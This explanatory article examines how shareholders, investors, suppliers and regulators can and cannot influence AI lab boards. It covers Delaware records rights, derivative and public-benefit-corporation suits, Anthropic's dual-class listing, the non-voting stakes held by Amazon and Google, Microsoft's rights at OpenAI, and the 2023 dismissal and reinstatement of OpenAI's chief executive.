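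Courts used to have considerable freedom to decide which records a shareholder needed. In *KT4 Partners v. Palantir* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court gave an investor in the data company Palantir access to emails because the company had handled some of the relevant business informally. Senate Bill 21, which Delaware passed in March 2025, narrowed that freedom. Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds SB 21!* (2026) says lawmakers wanted to counter the impression that companies were leaving the state, and partly aimed to limit the number of demands for records. Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Supreme Court* (2026) describes the targets as "vexatious" demands.

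The law now has a fixed list of records, which includes:

- the charter, the bylaws and the last three years' annual financial statements;
- minutes of shareholder meetings and messages to shareholders generally, also for three years;
- minutes of board and committee meetings, and the material that directors received for the decisions they took there;
- the forms on which directors and officers disclose ties that could affect their independence.

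Shareholders must describe the records they want and their purpose with reasonable precision, and each record must relate specifically to that purpose. The company can impose reasonable limits on how they use or share the information. If the company has no board minutes, the court can order it to produce the nearest equivalent. To get almost anything else, including most emails, shareholders must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the specific record is essential, which is difficult when they have not seen it.

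Delaware's Supreme Court upheld sections 1 and 3 of Senate Bill 21 on 27 February 2026, in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group*. Those sections protect certain deals in which directors or a controlling shareholder have a conflict of interest (Debevoise, *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Statutory Safe Harbor*, 2026). The court did not rule on the limits on records, which are in section 2 and remain in force.

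Section 220 also gives shareholders access to the company's shareholder list, and the new restrictions barely affect this right. In a contest for board seats, the list helps the challenger find and contact the other voters. It is much less useful where one holder already has the deciding vote. At Anthropic, for example, a complete list of Class A shareholders would not help anyone defeat a director whom the Trust elects.

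### Private reports and public filings

Large investors in private companies usually negotiate an investors' rights agreement when they buy shares, so they don't have to depend on section 220. The agreement typically entitles holders with a large enough stake to regular financial statements, the annual budget and visits to ask managers questions. Smaller shareholders, including most employees, get none of this. A private company doesn't have to publish its accounts either, so two people who own the same kind of share can know very different amounts about it.

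An investor can lose these contractual rights if enough other investors agree to amend the contract. KT4, the investor in the Palantir case, tried to use its information rights under such an agreement in 2016. Palantir then got enough other investors to consent to an amendment that effectively removed those rights. KT4 had to rely on its rights under section 220, which a company cannot take away by outvoting one investor. The Court of Chancery treated the amendment as one of the reasons to suspect wrongdoing.

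Once a company lists its shares, everyone gets much of the same information. The company must publish regular financial reports and announce certain important events promptly, and a federal rule, Regulation FD, generally bars it from giving important news to favoured investors first. Senior managers must also disclose their trades. For example, Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, reported selling 830,000 of the company's shares on 27 November 2026, eight days after the listing (Rao, 2026, *SEC Form 4*).

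Anthropic's listing also made many of its contracts public. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 33 exhibits were attached to the October filing, including an investors' rights agreement and financing contracts with Amazon, Broadcom and Google. But Anthropic blacked out large parts of the commercial agreements, such as chip prices and the revenue targets that Google's funding depends on. Federal rules let a company omit terms that it treats as confidential and considers unimportant to investors.

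Section 366 of the Delaware Code also requires a PBC to tell its shareholders, at least every two years, how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of people its conduct affects. The statement must set out the board's objectives, the standards it uses to measure progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of the results. However, the board chooses the objectives and standards, and the company does not have to publish the statement unless its charter or bylaws require it.

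Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis has argued that openness could be as powerful a check on Anthropic as the mechanisms in its structure. He told Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, that a listed company faces many questions and answers them partly to build trust with investors. But investors mostly ask about what affects the share price. In *Berkeley Law professor* (2026), an article about Anthropic's filing, Gadinis was less confident about safety failures. Insiders at companies such as Enron and Lehman Brothers knew of serious problems well before outsiders did. Anthropic has warned that its monitoring does not cover every use of its models and that it may lose sight of its own processes as Claude writes most of its code. It may therefore have no records of some problems for shareholders to obtain.

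### Suing the directors

A shareholder can bring two kinds of lawsuit. In a direct suit, the shareholder claims that the company or its directors harmed the shareholder personally, for instance by refusing to count their vote, and any money recovered goes to the shareholder. In a derivative suit, the shareholder sues on the company's behalf because its directors will not, and any money recovered goes to the company. Delaware courts tell the two apart by asking who suffered the harm and who would receive the remedy.

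Suppose the board of the invented firm sells Ruth a building worth $1,000 for $400. The firm has lost $600, so a suit to recover the money is derivative. If Paul sues and wins, Ruth pays $600 to the firm, not to Paul. Paul's 30% stake gains $180 in value, and Ruth's 60% stake gains $360. A shareholder with a tiny stake would gain almost nothing, so lawyers who receive part of the recovery usually drive these cases.

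Before suing on the firm's behalf, Paul must normally ask its board to sue. The court excuses this step only if at least half of the directors could not consider the request impartially, for example because they profited from the sale or depend on Ruth. Independent directors can therefore stop many derivative suits before they start. At Anthropic, this could make it harder to sue over a deal that favoured the founders, since the directors elected by the Trust would probably count as independent of them.

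Courts also try not to second-guess business decisions. Under the business judgment rule, they presume that directors acted in good faith, informed themselves and honestly believed that they were serving the company. If a lab's board spends $10 billion on a data centre that proves useless, shareholders who sue will lose unless they overcome that presumption. Delaware law lets a charter excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith.

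The presumption is much weaker when directors or a controlling shareholder have a personal interest in a deal, but Senate Bill 21 made such deals easier to defend. Mondaq advises companies to get approval for them from an informed committee of disinterested directors or from disinterested minority shareholders. *Rutledge* confirmed the bill's protection for these deals. The Court of Chancery can still hear claims that directors broke their duties, according to JD Supra's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21 Safe Harbor*, but shareholders will find them harder to win.

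Boeing's shareholders used company records to get past these obstacles. After two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, pension funds demanded records under section 220 and received more than 630,000 pages. They used board minutes and other records to argue that no board committee had been responsible for aircraft safety and that the directors had not regularly discussed it. In 2021, the Court of Chancery allowed the central claim to go ahead, because directors who make no real effort to oversee their company's most critical risk can be acting in bad faith. The case settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid to Boeing. The company also agreed to add a director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety.

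An AI lab's board could face a similar claim if it had no system for monitoring the dangers of its models. Shareholders can still demand board minutes, which were central to the Boeing case. But a board that regularly reviews the risks and then makes a poor decision is much less exposed to such a claim. The lawsuit brought one new director onto Boeing's board but did not change the shareholders' power to choose the others.

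Once a company is listed, investors who buy shares relying on a false or misleading statement can also sue directly under federal securities law. Neither the balancing duty of a PBC nor the business judgment rule excuses a false statement. A lab's public claims about safety therefore carry a legal risk if investors would consider them important. Companies reduce that risk by issuing long warnings. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* describes more than 90 pages of them in Anthropic's registration statement, including a warning that voting shareholders may find it difficult to replace directors and managers. A buyer would struggle to claim later that the company had hidden this difficulty.

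Companies can also limit where shareholders sue. Under Delaware law, a company's charter or bylaws can require that disputes about directors' duties be heard only in Delaware courts, but they cannot bar such claims from those courts or make shareholders who lose pay the company's legal fees. In 2020, Delaware's Supreme Court allowed charters to require that claims over false statements in a share offering go to federal court. Any such limits at Anthropic would be in its charter and bylaws, which are among the exhibits Rijo lists.

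### Suing a public benefit corporation

Section 365 requires a PBC's directors to balance different interests but does not set how much weight each gets. It also protects directors who inform themselves and are impartial, unless nobody with sound judgment would approve their decision. If they have no conflict of interest, failing to strike the right balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty unless the charter provides otherwise. Owning the company's shares does not by itself create a conflict.

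The Court of Chancery relied on this protection when it dismissed *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park* in July 2026. MPower Financing, a PBC that finances international students, was short of cash in early 2025, and two of its lenders offered it $20 million. The deal would also convert their existing loans into shares, raising their stake from around 25% to nearly 85% (*Delaware Chancery*, 2026). Other shareholders sued, accusing the special committee that had assessed the deal of breaching its duties, although its members were independent and had no personal interest in the outcome (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

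Under the *Revlon* duty, named after a 1986 case, directors of an ordinary company who sell control must seek the best price reasonably available to shareholders. The court held that this duty does not apply to a PBC's directors. Gadinis gave Ortutay the example of Elon Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter. The offer was so high that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought Musk the wrong person to run a public forum, but a PBC's board could have refused.

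The court suggested that it might examine a sale of control at a PBC more closely than an ordinary decision, but Reed Smith points out that it never explained what this "PBC enhanced scrutiny" would involve. Weil counts nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs that have listed or plan to, and notes that rulings on their directors' duties remain scarce. For now, the law strongly protects PBC directors whether they put safety ahead of profit or profit ahead of safety, provided that they inform themselves and have no conflict of interest.

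Few shareholders can bring such a case. Ordinary derivative suits have no minimum shareholding, as H2O notes, but under section 367, shareholders who sue to enforce the balancing duty must together own at least 2% of the company's shares. At a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%.

At Anthropic's public offering price of $83 a share, the $2 million threshold comes to 24,097 shares. One hundred people could meet it together with 241 shares each, worth about $20,000 per person. Without the $2 million alternative, the threshold would be much higher, since 2% of just the 1.127 billion shares in the offering cost about $1.87 billion. OpenAI Group has no listed shares, so the full 2% applies. At a private company worth $500 billion, for example, 2% would be $10 billion in shares.

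The value on the day of the lawsuit is what counts, so the number of shares needed rises as the price falls:

| Anthropic share price | Shares needed to reach $2 million |
| --- | --- |
| $83 (offer price) | 24,097 |
| $90 | 22,223 |
| $41.50 (half the offer price) | 48,193 |

A group that barely qualified at $83 would therefore lose its right to start a case if the price dropped, which is when it might most want to sue. Large funds would still qualify easily. Shareholders who qualify can sue over a failure to protect the public benefit as well as over lost profits, but the public cannot bring such a suit. State attorneys general have separate powers over charities. *Musk v. OpenAI* concerned the nonprofit's promises, not the duty to protect the public benefit.

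### Selling the shares

Shareholders who have given up on a board can sell their shares if there is a market for them. Private companies usually restrict share transfers, so employees and small investors may have to wait until the company arranges a sale. Anthropic's Class A shares trade on Nasdaq, where anyone free to sell can do so within seconds.

When shareholders sell, the buyer pays them, so no money leaves the company. Selling affects the board only if enough people sell to push the price down. In an ordinary company, a low price attracts hostile bidders and activist investors who hope to replace the directors and profit from a recovery. That threat largely disappears when the board seats belong to someone who won't sell or give them up.

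A falling share price still makes it more expensive to raise money. Anthropic received about $91.6 billion for the 1.103 billion shares it sold in the offering at $83 each. At half that price, it would have had to issue another 1.103 billion shares to raise the same amount, leaving every existing shareholder with a smaller part of the company. It also sold about $26 billion of Class N shares at the same price to seven business partners, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

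Managers and staff lose wealth directly when the share price falls because so much of their pay is in shares. After the sale in November, Rao directly held about 2 million shares and options to buy another 11.1 million at $1.30 each. Each $1 fall in the share price cuts the value of that holding by about $13 million on paper. A long decline would also make it harder to keep researchers whom competitors want to hire. The board therefore has to care about the share price even if no shareholder can vote against the directors.

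The trustees who elect most of Anthropic's directors have no such stake. Gadinis describes the argument that these directors could therefore put the public interest first and comfortably withstand a falling share price. That is plausible for a while, especially since Anthropic had about $131 billion before the offering. But its computing commitments are several times larger than its cash, and it can meet them only by earning or raising much more. If it needs to sell more shares, investors who cannot remove the directors can still refuse to buy or demand a lower price.

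## Why do some investors have more or less power than their stake suggests?

Investors can demand special rights as a condition of buying shares. Venture investors, who fund young companies, usually ask for board seats and vetoes, so a fund with 15% of a company can often stop its sale. At Anthropic, by contrast, Amazon and Google accepted stakes without votes. Together they own more than a quarter of the company, but their influence comes from contracts.

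### Preferred stock, reserved seats and vetoes

Young companies normally sell preferred stock to venture investors, while founders and employees hold common stock. If someone buys the company or it closes, preferred shareholders get their money back before common shareholders receive anything. They can instead convert their shares into common stock if that would pay them more.

The charter often reserves a board seat for preferred shareholders. Anthropic's, for example, elected one director while the company was private. Most charters also contain protective provisions, which require the preferred shareholders' consent for certain steps, typically including selling the company, changing the charter, enlarging the board and issuing new shares that rank ahead of the existing ones. Investors can use these provisions to block such steps, but not to make the company take them.

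Suppose the invented firm replaces each of its 100 shares with 8.5 new ones, so that Ines holds 85, Paul 255 and Ruth 510. It then sells 150 preferred shares to Vera, a venture investor, for $3,000, or $20 each, which gives her 15% of the company. Common shareholders elect four of the five directors and preferred shareholders elect one. A sale of the company needs the board's approval, a majority of all 1,000 votes and the consent of the holders of most of the preferred stock.

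| Decision | Who decides | Result if Ruth and Vera disagree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four of the board seats | 850 common shares | Ruth fills all four |
| The fifth seat | 150 preferred shares | Vera fills it |
| Replacing the chief executive | The five directors | Ruth's four directors win |
| Selling the company | The board, all shares, then the preferred shares alone | Vera can block it |

Now a buyer offers $12,000 for the whole firm. Vera would take her $3,000 back, since 15% of the price is only $1,800. The other three would share the remaining $9,000, of which Ruth would get $5,400. Ruth may be happy with that, but Vera would make no profit and might prefer to wait. She would do better by converting if the price were above $20,000. At $40,000, for example, she would receive $6,000. Ruth has 51% of the votes and four friendly directors, but she still has to persuade Vera or pay for her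 consent.

Vera's veto depends on her share of the preferred stock, not of the company. If the firm later sells 200 more preferred shares of the same class to other funds, Vera will hold only 150 of 350 and will need another holder's support to block anything. Investors who expect this sometimes negotiate a veto granted to them by name.

### Voting agreements, drag-along rights and observers

Shareholders can also agree with each other in writing how they will vote, under Section 218 of the Delaware Code. Founders and investors often promise to support each other's board candidates. A shareholder can go further and hand over the vote entirely by granting a proxy that cannot be withdrawn. Rijo found two such proxies among the exhibits to Anthropic's October filing, which let Dario Amodei vote shares belonging to two charities.

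A drag-along right stops a small shareholder from holding up a sale. Everyone who signs a drag-along agreement promises to support a sale once certain shareholders have approved it. If Ruth and Vera both wanted to accept an offer, Paul would have to vote his 255 shares in favour and sell on the agreed terms. The agreement can also include a promise not to ask a court for a fair price. In *Manti Holdings v. Authentix* (2021), Delaware's Supreme Court held a group of investors to that promise, although the sale had left them with little or nothing.

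An investor without a board seat may ask to send an observer, who attends board meetings and receives the papers but cannot vote. Observers can still argue for a course of action, and they learn about plans early, which is valuable to an investor that is also a supplier or a competitor. The board can usually ask an observer to leave during sensitive discussions.

Most of these rights, including the reserved seat and the vetoes, end when a company lists its shares, because the charter normally converts all preferred stock into common stock if the offering is large enough. Vera would then have 150 ordinary votes out of 1,000, or a smaller share of the vote once the firm had sold new shares to the public. A founder or investor who wants special powers after a listing needs a new share class, such as Anthropic's Class F, or a separate contract with the company.

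### The dispute over contracts that bind the board

When Ken Moelis took his investment bank public in 2014, he kept control through both high-vote shares and a contract. The shares gave him 96.8% of the votes, according to InvestmentNews' *Delaware court kills pension fund's nine-year challenge to Moelis & Company control* (2026). In the contract, the company agreed to get his approval for 18 categories of decision, which covered most of what a board does. The prospectus disclosed all this, according to Akin's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery in Moelis Stockholder-Agreement Dispute*.

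A Florida firefighters' pension fund, which had owned shares since 2014, sued in March 2023. In February 2024, the Court of Chancery struck down most of the terms the fund had challenged. Section 141(a) of Delaware's corporate law puts the board in charge unless the charter provides otherwise, and these terms were in a contract instead. Vice Chancellor Travis Laster accepted that the company could lawfully have given Moelis much of the same power by writing it into the charter as the rights of a special share.

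The ruling alarmed investors because it cast doubt on thousands of similar agreements with founders and private equity firms, according to *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Key Corporate Governance Ruling* by Neff, Gerber and colleagues. Within months, Delaware's legislature added section 122(18) to the corporation law. Since 1 August 2024, the section has let a company promise a current or future shareholder that it will not take certain actions, or will take them only with someone's consent. The board must get something in return, and the contract cannot contain a term that would be illegal in a charter. Directors still owe their usual duties, so shareholders can sue over the decision to sign such a contract.

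Dozens of law professors urged lawmakers to reject the change. Shareholders vote on charter amendments but not on contracts, so a board can now give away much of its authority without their approval. Supporters replied that companies had made these agreements for decades and that investors had relied on them when deciding how much to pay. Both points are fair, but the professors' objection is weaker when share buyers could read the agreement before investing, as they could at Moelis.

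The new section did not apply to lawsuits that shareholders had already filed. In July 2024, Laster struck down similar terms at the software company N-able, even though its charter referred to the agreement that contained them. In January 2026, Delaware's Supreme Court reversed the *Moelis* decision because the pension fund had sued too late. O'Connell and Lagoumis (2026) explain in *Moelis & Co. v. W. Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund* that a challenge can come too late if a contract is voidable, but not if it is void, meaning that the company had no lawful way to achieve the same result. Moelis's terms were at most voidable, and the fund had waited nearly nine years when the usual limit is three.

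The court therefore never decided whether the terms were valid. It also did not rule on the new section 122(18), as Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Ruling in Moelis* (2026) notes, so the section's limits remain unsettled. This matters little for the special shares that control the boards of Anthropic and OpenAI Group, because the companies' charters create those shares. It could matter more for an investor whose only protection is a contract with the company.

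### Why Amazon and Google own shares without votes

Amazon first invested in Anthropic by buying notes, a form of loan, that could convert into non-voting stock. It paid $1.25 billion in September 2023 and $2.75 billion in March 2024. Google bought both non-voting shares and convertible notes. By early 2025 it owned 14% of Anthropic, but its terms capped its stake at 15% and gave it no votes, board seat or board observer, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Google owns 14 percent of generative AI business Anthropic*.

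After the listing in November 2026, Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%, all in Class N shares. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, valued these stakes at about $161 billion and $147 billion, based on the $83 offer price. Amazon had invested about $18 billion and Google about $33 billion, including the shares Google bought alongside the public offering. Amazon also has unconverted notes that would raise its stake to 23.6%, but it can convert them only while it owns 12% or less, and it chose not to waive that cap for the listing.

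Competition law is one reason for investors to accept shares without votes. In the United States, a company must notify the government before it buys a large block of voting shares in another company. Buying non-voting shares does not trigger this requirement, though the authorities can still challenge the purchase afterwards. Another law generally bars a person or company from being represented on the boards of two competitors. This could affect Amazon and Google, which both sell AI models that compete with Claude. Google had particular reason to be careful because the Justice Department had once proposed making it sell its stakes in AI companies.

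Accounting rules may also have given Amazon and Google a reason to accept non-voting stock, though this is a guess. Under these rules, an investor with at least 20% of a company's votes is presumed to have significant influence over it, and normally has to report its portion of the company's losses as its own. Microsoft accounts for its stake in OpenAI this way, which cut its profit by $3.1 billion in one quarter of 2025. An investor without that influence can instead report changes in the value of its shares. Amazon recorded gains of $62.9 billion on private investments in the first nine months of 2026, mostly from Anthropic.

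Commercial contracts are probably the most important reason. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the computing capacity. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell Claude to their own cloud customers and keep a fee. These sales brought in 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 but about 44% between January and September 2026, according to Lichtenberg. Contracts like these let partners make money from Anthropic's growth without having to control its board.

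The partners also give up little when they sell. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that Class N shares generally become Class A shares when an unaffiliated buyer acquires them. Because the buyer gets a vote, the seller doesn't need to discount the shares for lacking one. But all Class A shares together can never carry more than 49.9% of the general vote, so even if Amazon's whole stake became voting stock, its new owners could not outvote the founders.

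### Microsoft's rights at OpenAI

Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 and had put in more than $13 billion by early 2025. *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), a decision by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, describes Microsoft's rights. The 2019 and 2021 agreements let Microsoft appoint a director to the nonprofit's board, but it never did, and the 2023 agreement removed the right. From then on, Microsoft could vote only on matters such as the usual protections for a financial investor, and the nonprofit controlled the company that managed the business.

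In December 2023, after the nonprofit's board dismissed and then reinstated Sam Altman as chief executive, Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to OpenAI's board meetings. It gave up that right in July 2024, while competition authorities were examining the partnership. OpenAI said it would keep its partners informed through regular meetings instead, so Microsoft kept its access to OpenAI's managers.

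Microsoft's commercial agreements with OpenAI gave it much more power than its governance rights did. For years, only Microsoft could supply OpenAI's computing, and it had an exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology, with exceptions that included artificial general intelligence. The two companies shared revenue, and each could sell products based on the technology. In January 2025, Microsoft agreed to let OpenAI buy new capacity elsewhere if Microsoft declined to provide it. Microsoft gave up that right of first refusal when OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, but OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

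### How regulators looked for influence without votes

The CMA can review a deal only if one company has gained enough control over another. British law recognises three levels of control. The highest is a controlling interest, which usually means most of the votes. Below it is "de facto control", the ability to determine a company's commercial policy in practice. The lowest is "material influence", the ability to affect that policy without determining it. The CMA considers votes, board seats and whether a company depends so heavily on a supplier or lender that it has to take their wishes into account. It can also review a move up from one level to another.

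Microsoft accepted that it had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019. When the CMA opened its investigation in December 2023, it was too late to review how Microsoft had gained that influence, so it examined whether the influence had since become de facto control. OpenAI at first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither material influence nor de facto control. It later supplied examples of how Microsoft had used its position, and internal documents supported part of that account. Microsoft's control of computing had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with companies that used other clouds. In early 2023, OpenAI also consulted Microsoft about a joint project with a software company that competed with a Microsoft product, and the project did not go ahead.

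Other evidence pointed to limits on Microsoft's power. OpenAI made a deal with Apple, raised $6.6 billion in October 2024 from a group that included new outside investors, and arranged to get computing power from other companies. The CMA concluded that Microsoft was influential in the crisis of November 2023 but did not drive events. In March 2025, it decided that Microsoft had "a high degree of material influence" but not de facto control. It found that it had no power to review the partnership because Microsoft's influence was already considerable in 2019 and had not clearly risen to de facto control since then.

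By contrast, the CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) found that Google did not have even material influence over Anthropic. Google had no votes or board seat, and no trustee of the Long-Term Benefit Trust was known to have worked at Google. A side letter, first signed in October 2022, entitled Google to consult and advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues. The CMA accepted that such a right could contribute to influence, but other investors had the same or similar rights. Anthropic was also free to buy computing and sell its models elsewhere, which Weil considers central to the decision.

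The CMA never decided whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic, though Amazon also had consultation rights and was Anthropic's main cloud provider. In *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), it applied a simpler test and found that Anthropic's UK sales were no more than £70 million a year and that the two companies together did not supply a quarter of any relevant market in the UK. Both Anthropic decisions date from 2024, when Amazon had invested $4 billion and Anthropic's spending commitments were far smaller, so they are weak evidence about Amazon's and other investors' influence today.

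In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used its power to demand documents from all five companies. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) is a staff report that did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. It often omits which company had which right. At least one cloud partner could consult with the lab's leadership, and at least one received advance notice of important decisions. One contract effectively stopped a lab from releasing a new model on its own service before it was available on the partner's cloud. One cloud company saw its partner's weekly revenue figures, which a competitor would normally never get.

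The FTC staff also found that the labs had to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services, which reduces the investors' risk. One cloud company noted internally that it could rent the equipment to someone else or use it itself if its partner ran out of money.

### What suppliers and lenders can do

A lab needs enough computing to train and sell its models, so a supplier that controls scarce capacity has a strong position in any negotiation. Anthropic has warned investors that its cloud providers may prioritize their own needs, or those of other AI companies they have invested in. But this leverage depends on the lab's alternatives. OpenAI reduced Microsoft's leverage by finding other suppliers, and Anthropic has two large cloud partners that compete with each other. The partners also risk losing business. If Google pushed Anthropic away, it could lose a customer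 that has promised it more than $121 billion.

Licences to a lab's technology also protect a partner if the relationship breaks down. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in November 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation". A partner with such rights has less to lose if negotiations fail, which makes the lab's threat to leave less convincing. The partner still cannot tell the lab's board which models to develop, and the CMA found that OpenAI made those decisions itself.

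Financing can come with conditions as well. In April 2026, Google agreed to invest $10 billion in Anthropic immediately and up to $30 billion more if the company met performance targets (Bloomberg Government, *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic*, 2026). The chipmaker AMD promised up to $5 billion as Anthropic received and installed its chips. Zinner calculates that the two companies' purchases at the listing used up $12.5 billion of this conditional money, leaving $10 billion from Google and $2.5 billion from AMD (*Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026). Broadcom has offered up to $42 billion in loans, but only to cover rent on equipment that Anthropic leases from it. The interest rate is normally 9% but rises to 13% on loans made while Anthropic is in a "breach period" under the contract.

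Zinner cautions that these terms do not prove that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. They can still affect its decisions. If the board delayed a model for safety reasons and revenue fell short of Google's target, Anthropic could lose access to some of the remaining $10 billion, even if no one at Google objected to the delay. The directors would have to weigh that risk in advance, but they could accept it, and Google would have no vote to replace them.

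## How was OpenAI's board replaced in 2023 when investors had no vote?

On 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Four days later it agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. Investors and employees had no vote, but they got a new board after nearly all the staff threatened to leave and Microsoft offered to hire them.

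### The capped-profit company

By 2019, OpenAI's leaders wanted far more money for computing and staff than donors would give. OpenAI therefore set up a for-profit business, OpenAI LP, whose investors and employees had a right to its profits up to a fixed limit (OpenAI, 2019). For the first investors, the limit was 100 times the money they put in. Profits above the limit belonged to the nonprofit.

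An investor who put in $10 million, for example, could receive at most $1 billion. If the investor's share of the profits would otherwise have been $3 billion, the nonprofit would get the other $2 billion. Microsoft initially invested $1 billion, and its cap was also 100 times that, or $100 billion, according to Alnoor Ebrahim of Tufts University. The cap would therefore matter only if OpenAI became enormously profitable. *Non-profit motives* describes a later rule change that loosened the cap, raising it by 20% a year from 2025, which would double it in about four years.

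These claims on profit gave investors no say over directors. OpenAI LP was a limited partnership, in which a general partner runs the business and the limited partners only contribute money. The general partner, a company wholly owned by the nonprofit, also managed OpenAI Global, the subsidiary in which Microsoft invested. The nonprofit's board therefore controlled every layer of the business. The nonprofit had no shareholders, so its sitting directors chose any new directors.

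OpenAI warned investors in OpenAI Global's operating agreement that the company "may never make a profit" and had no obligation to make one, as quoted in *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024). It also told them they would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", since it was hard to know what role money would play once artificial general intelligence existed.

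To limit conflicts of interest, OpenAI also allowed only a minority of the nonprofit's directors to hold a financial stake in the business, and barred those directors from voting when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Not for Private Gain, which opposed OpenAI's later restructuring, cites Altman's May 2023 testimony to Congress that this structure kept the company focused on its mission. Six months after that testimony, the board used its control under this structure to dismiss him.

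### Six directors and four votes

The nonprofit's board had eight members in March 2019 but only six by November 2023. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, were unlikely to vote to remove Altman, so the other four members all had to agree.

| Director | Position | Part in the dismissal | Seat after the settlement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sam Altman | Chief executive | Lost his job and seat | No, but rejoined in March 2024 |
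| Greg Brockman | President and board chairman | Lost his seat, then quit | No |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist | Voted for it, then changed sides | No |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | Voted for it | Yes |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | Voted for it | No |
| Helen Toner | AI policy researcher | Voted for it | No |

Sutskever testified in October 2025, in a lawsuit brought by OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk, that he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year. This had not seemed feasible to him until several directors left and Altman no longer had an obviously friendly majority.

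The empty seats mattered to Altman's side too. In October 2023, Toner had co-written a paper that said the release of ChatGPT pushed competitors to rush or bypass their own safety reviews. Sutskever discussed with Altman whether Toner should leave the board, and at one point supported it. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, quoted by Willison (2023), argued that removing Toner would have given Altman a temporary majority, which he could have used to fill the empty seats with allies. Gwern was guessing at Altman's motives, but without Toner the board would have had five members, and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever could have outvoted the other two.

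The complaints that led to the dismissal came partly from Altman's own executives. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, gave Sutskever screenshots and other material, which he turned into a 52-page memo for the independent directors. Toner testified that this strengthened the board's existing concerns about deceit and resistance to oversight (Field, 2026, *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*). Her best-known example was that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch on social media (Daily Journal, 2026, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*). Altman testified that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he "was not trying to deceive the board" (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

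### From dismissal to return

The four directors signed the document dismissing Altman on Thursday 16 November. The next day, OpenAI (2023) announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had made the directors' job harder. Murati became interim chief executive. The board removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay as president. He quit that day, and three more people left within hours, including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki (SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023)).

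Over the weekend, the directors negotiated with Altman about his return and also looked for a way to manage without him. They discussed merging with Anthropic and making its chief executive, Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI. Toner testified that this seemed "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options", according to Lopatto (2026). OpenAI had already declared in 2019 that it would merge with a like-minded organisation, even at investors' expense, to avoid a dangerous race. Sutskever opposed the merger and recalled that the talks soon ended over practical obstacles Anthropic had raised.

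On Sunday 19 November, the board announced that it stood by its decision. Murati had been trying to rehire Altman and Brockman, so the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming company Twitch. Altman texted Murati that D'Angelo was trying to get the board to agree to a new "configuration". Altman added that he and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had told D'Angelo it wouldn't work.

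Microsoft then hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI subsidiary, and Nadella offered jobs to all of OpenAI's staff. In an open letter, employees threatened to move there unless the board resigned and reinstated both men. By Monday, more than 700 of roughly 750 employees had signed, according to Fortune (2023). Field puts the final number at more than 750, so the workforce must have been slightly larger than Fortune's estimate. Murati's name came first on the list, and Sutskever signed too. Even Shear threatened to resign unless the board showed him evidence of wrongdoing by Altman, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.

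The two sides reached a deal on Tuesday 21 November. Altman returned as chief executive. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chairman, and the economist Larry Summers took the third seat. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back. Microsoft got its board observer.

### How the seats changed hands

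OpenAI's nonprofit had no voters who could remove its directors, so the quickest way to change its board was for the directors to resign and the board to elect successors. With Altman and Brockman gone, the board had four members. Even after Sutskever changed sides, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner could have outvoted him three to one. In an ordinary Delaware company, holders of a majority of the votes could have removed all four directors by written consent.

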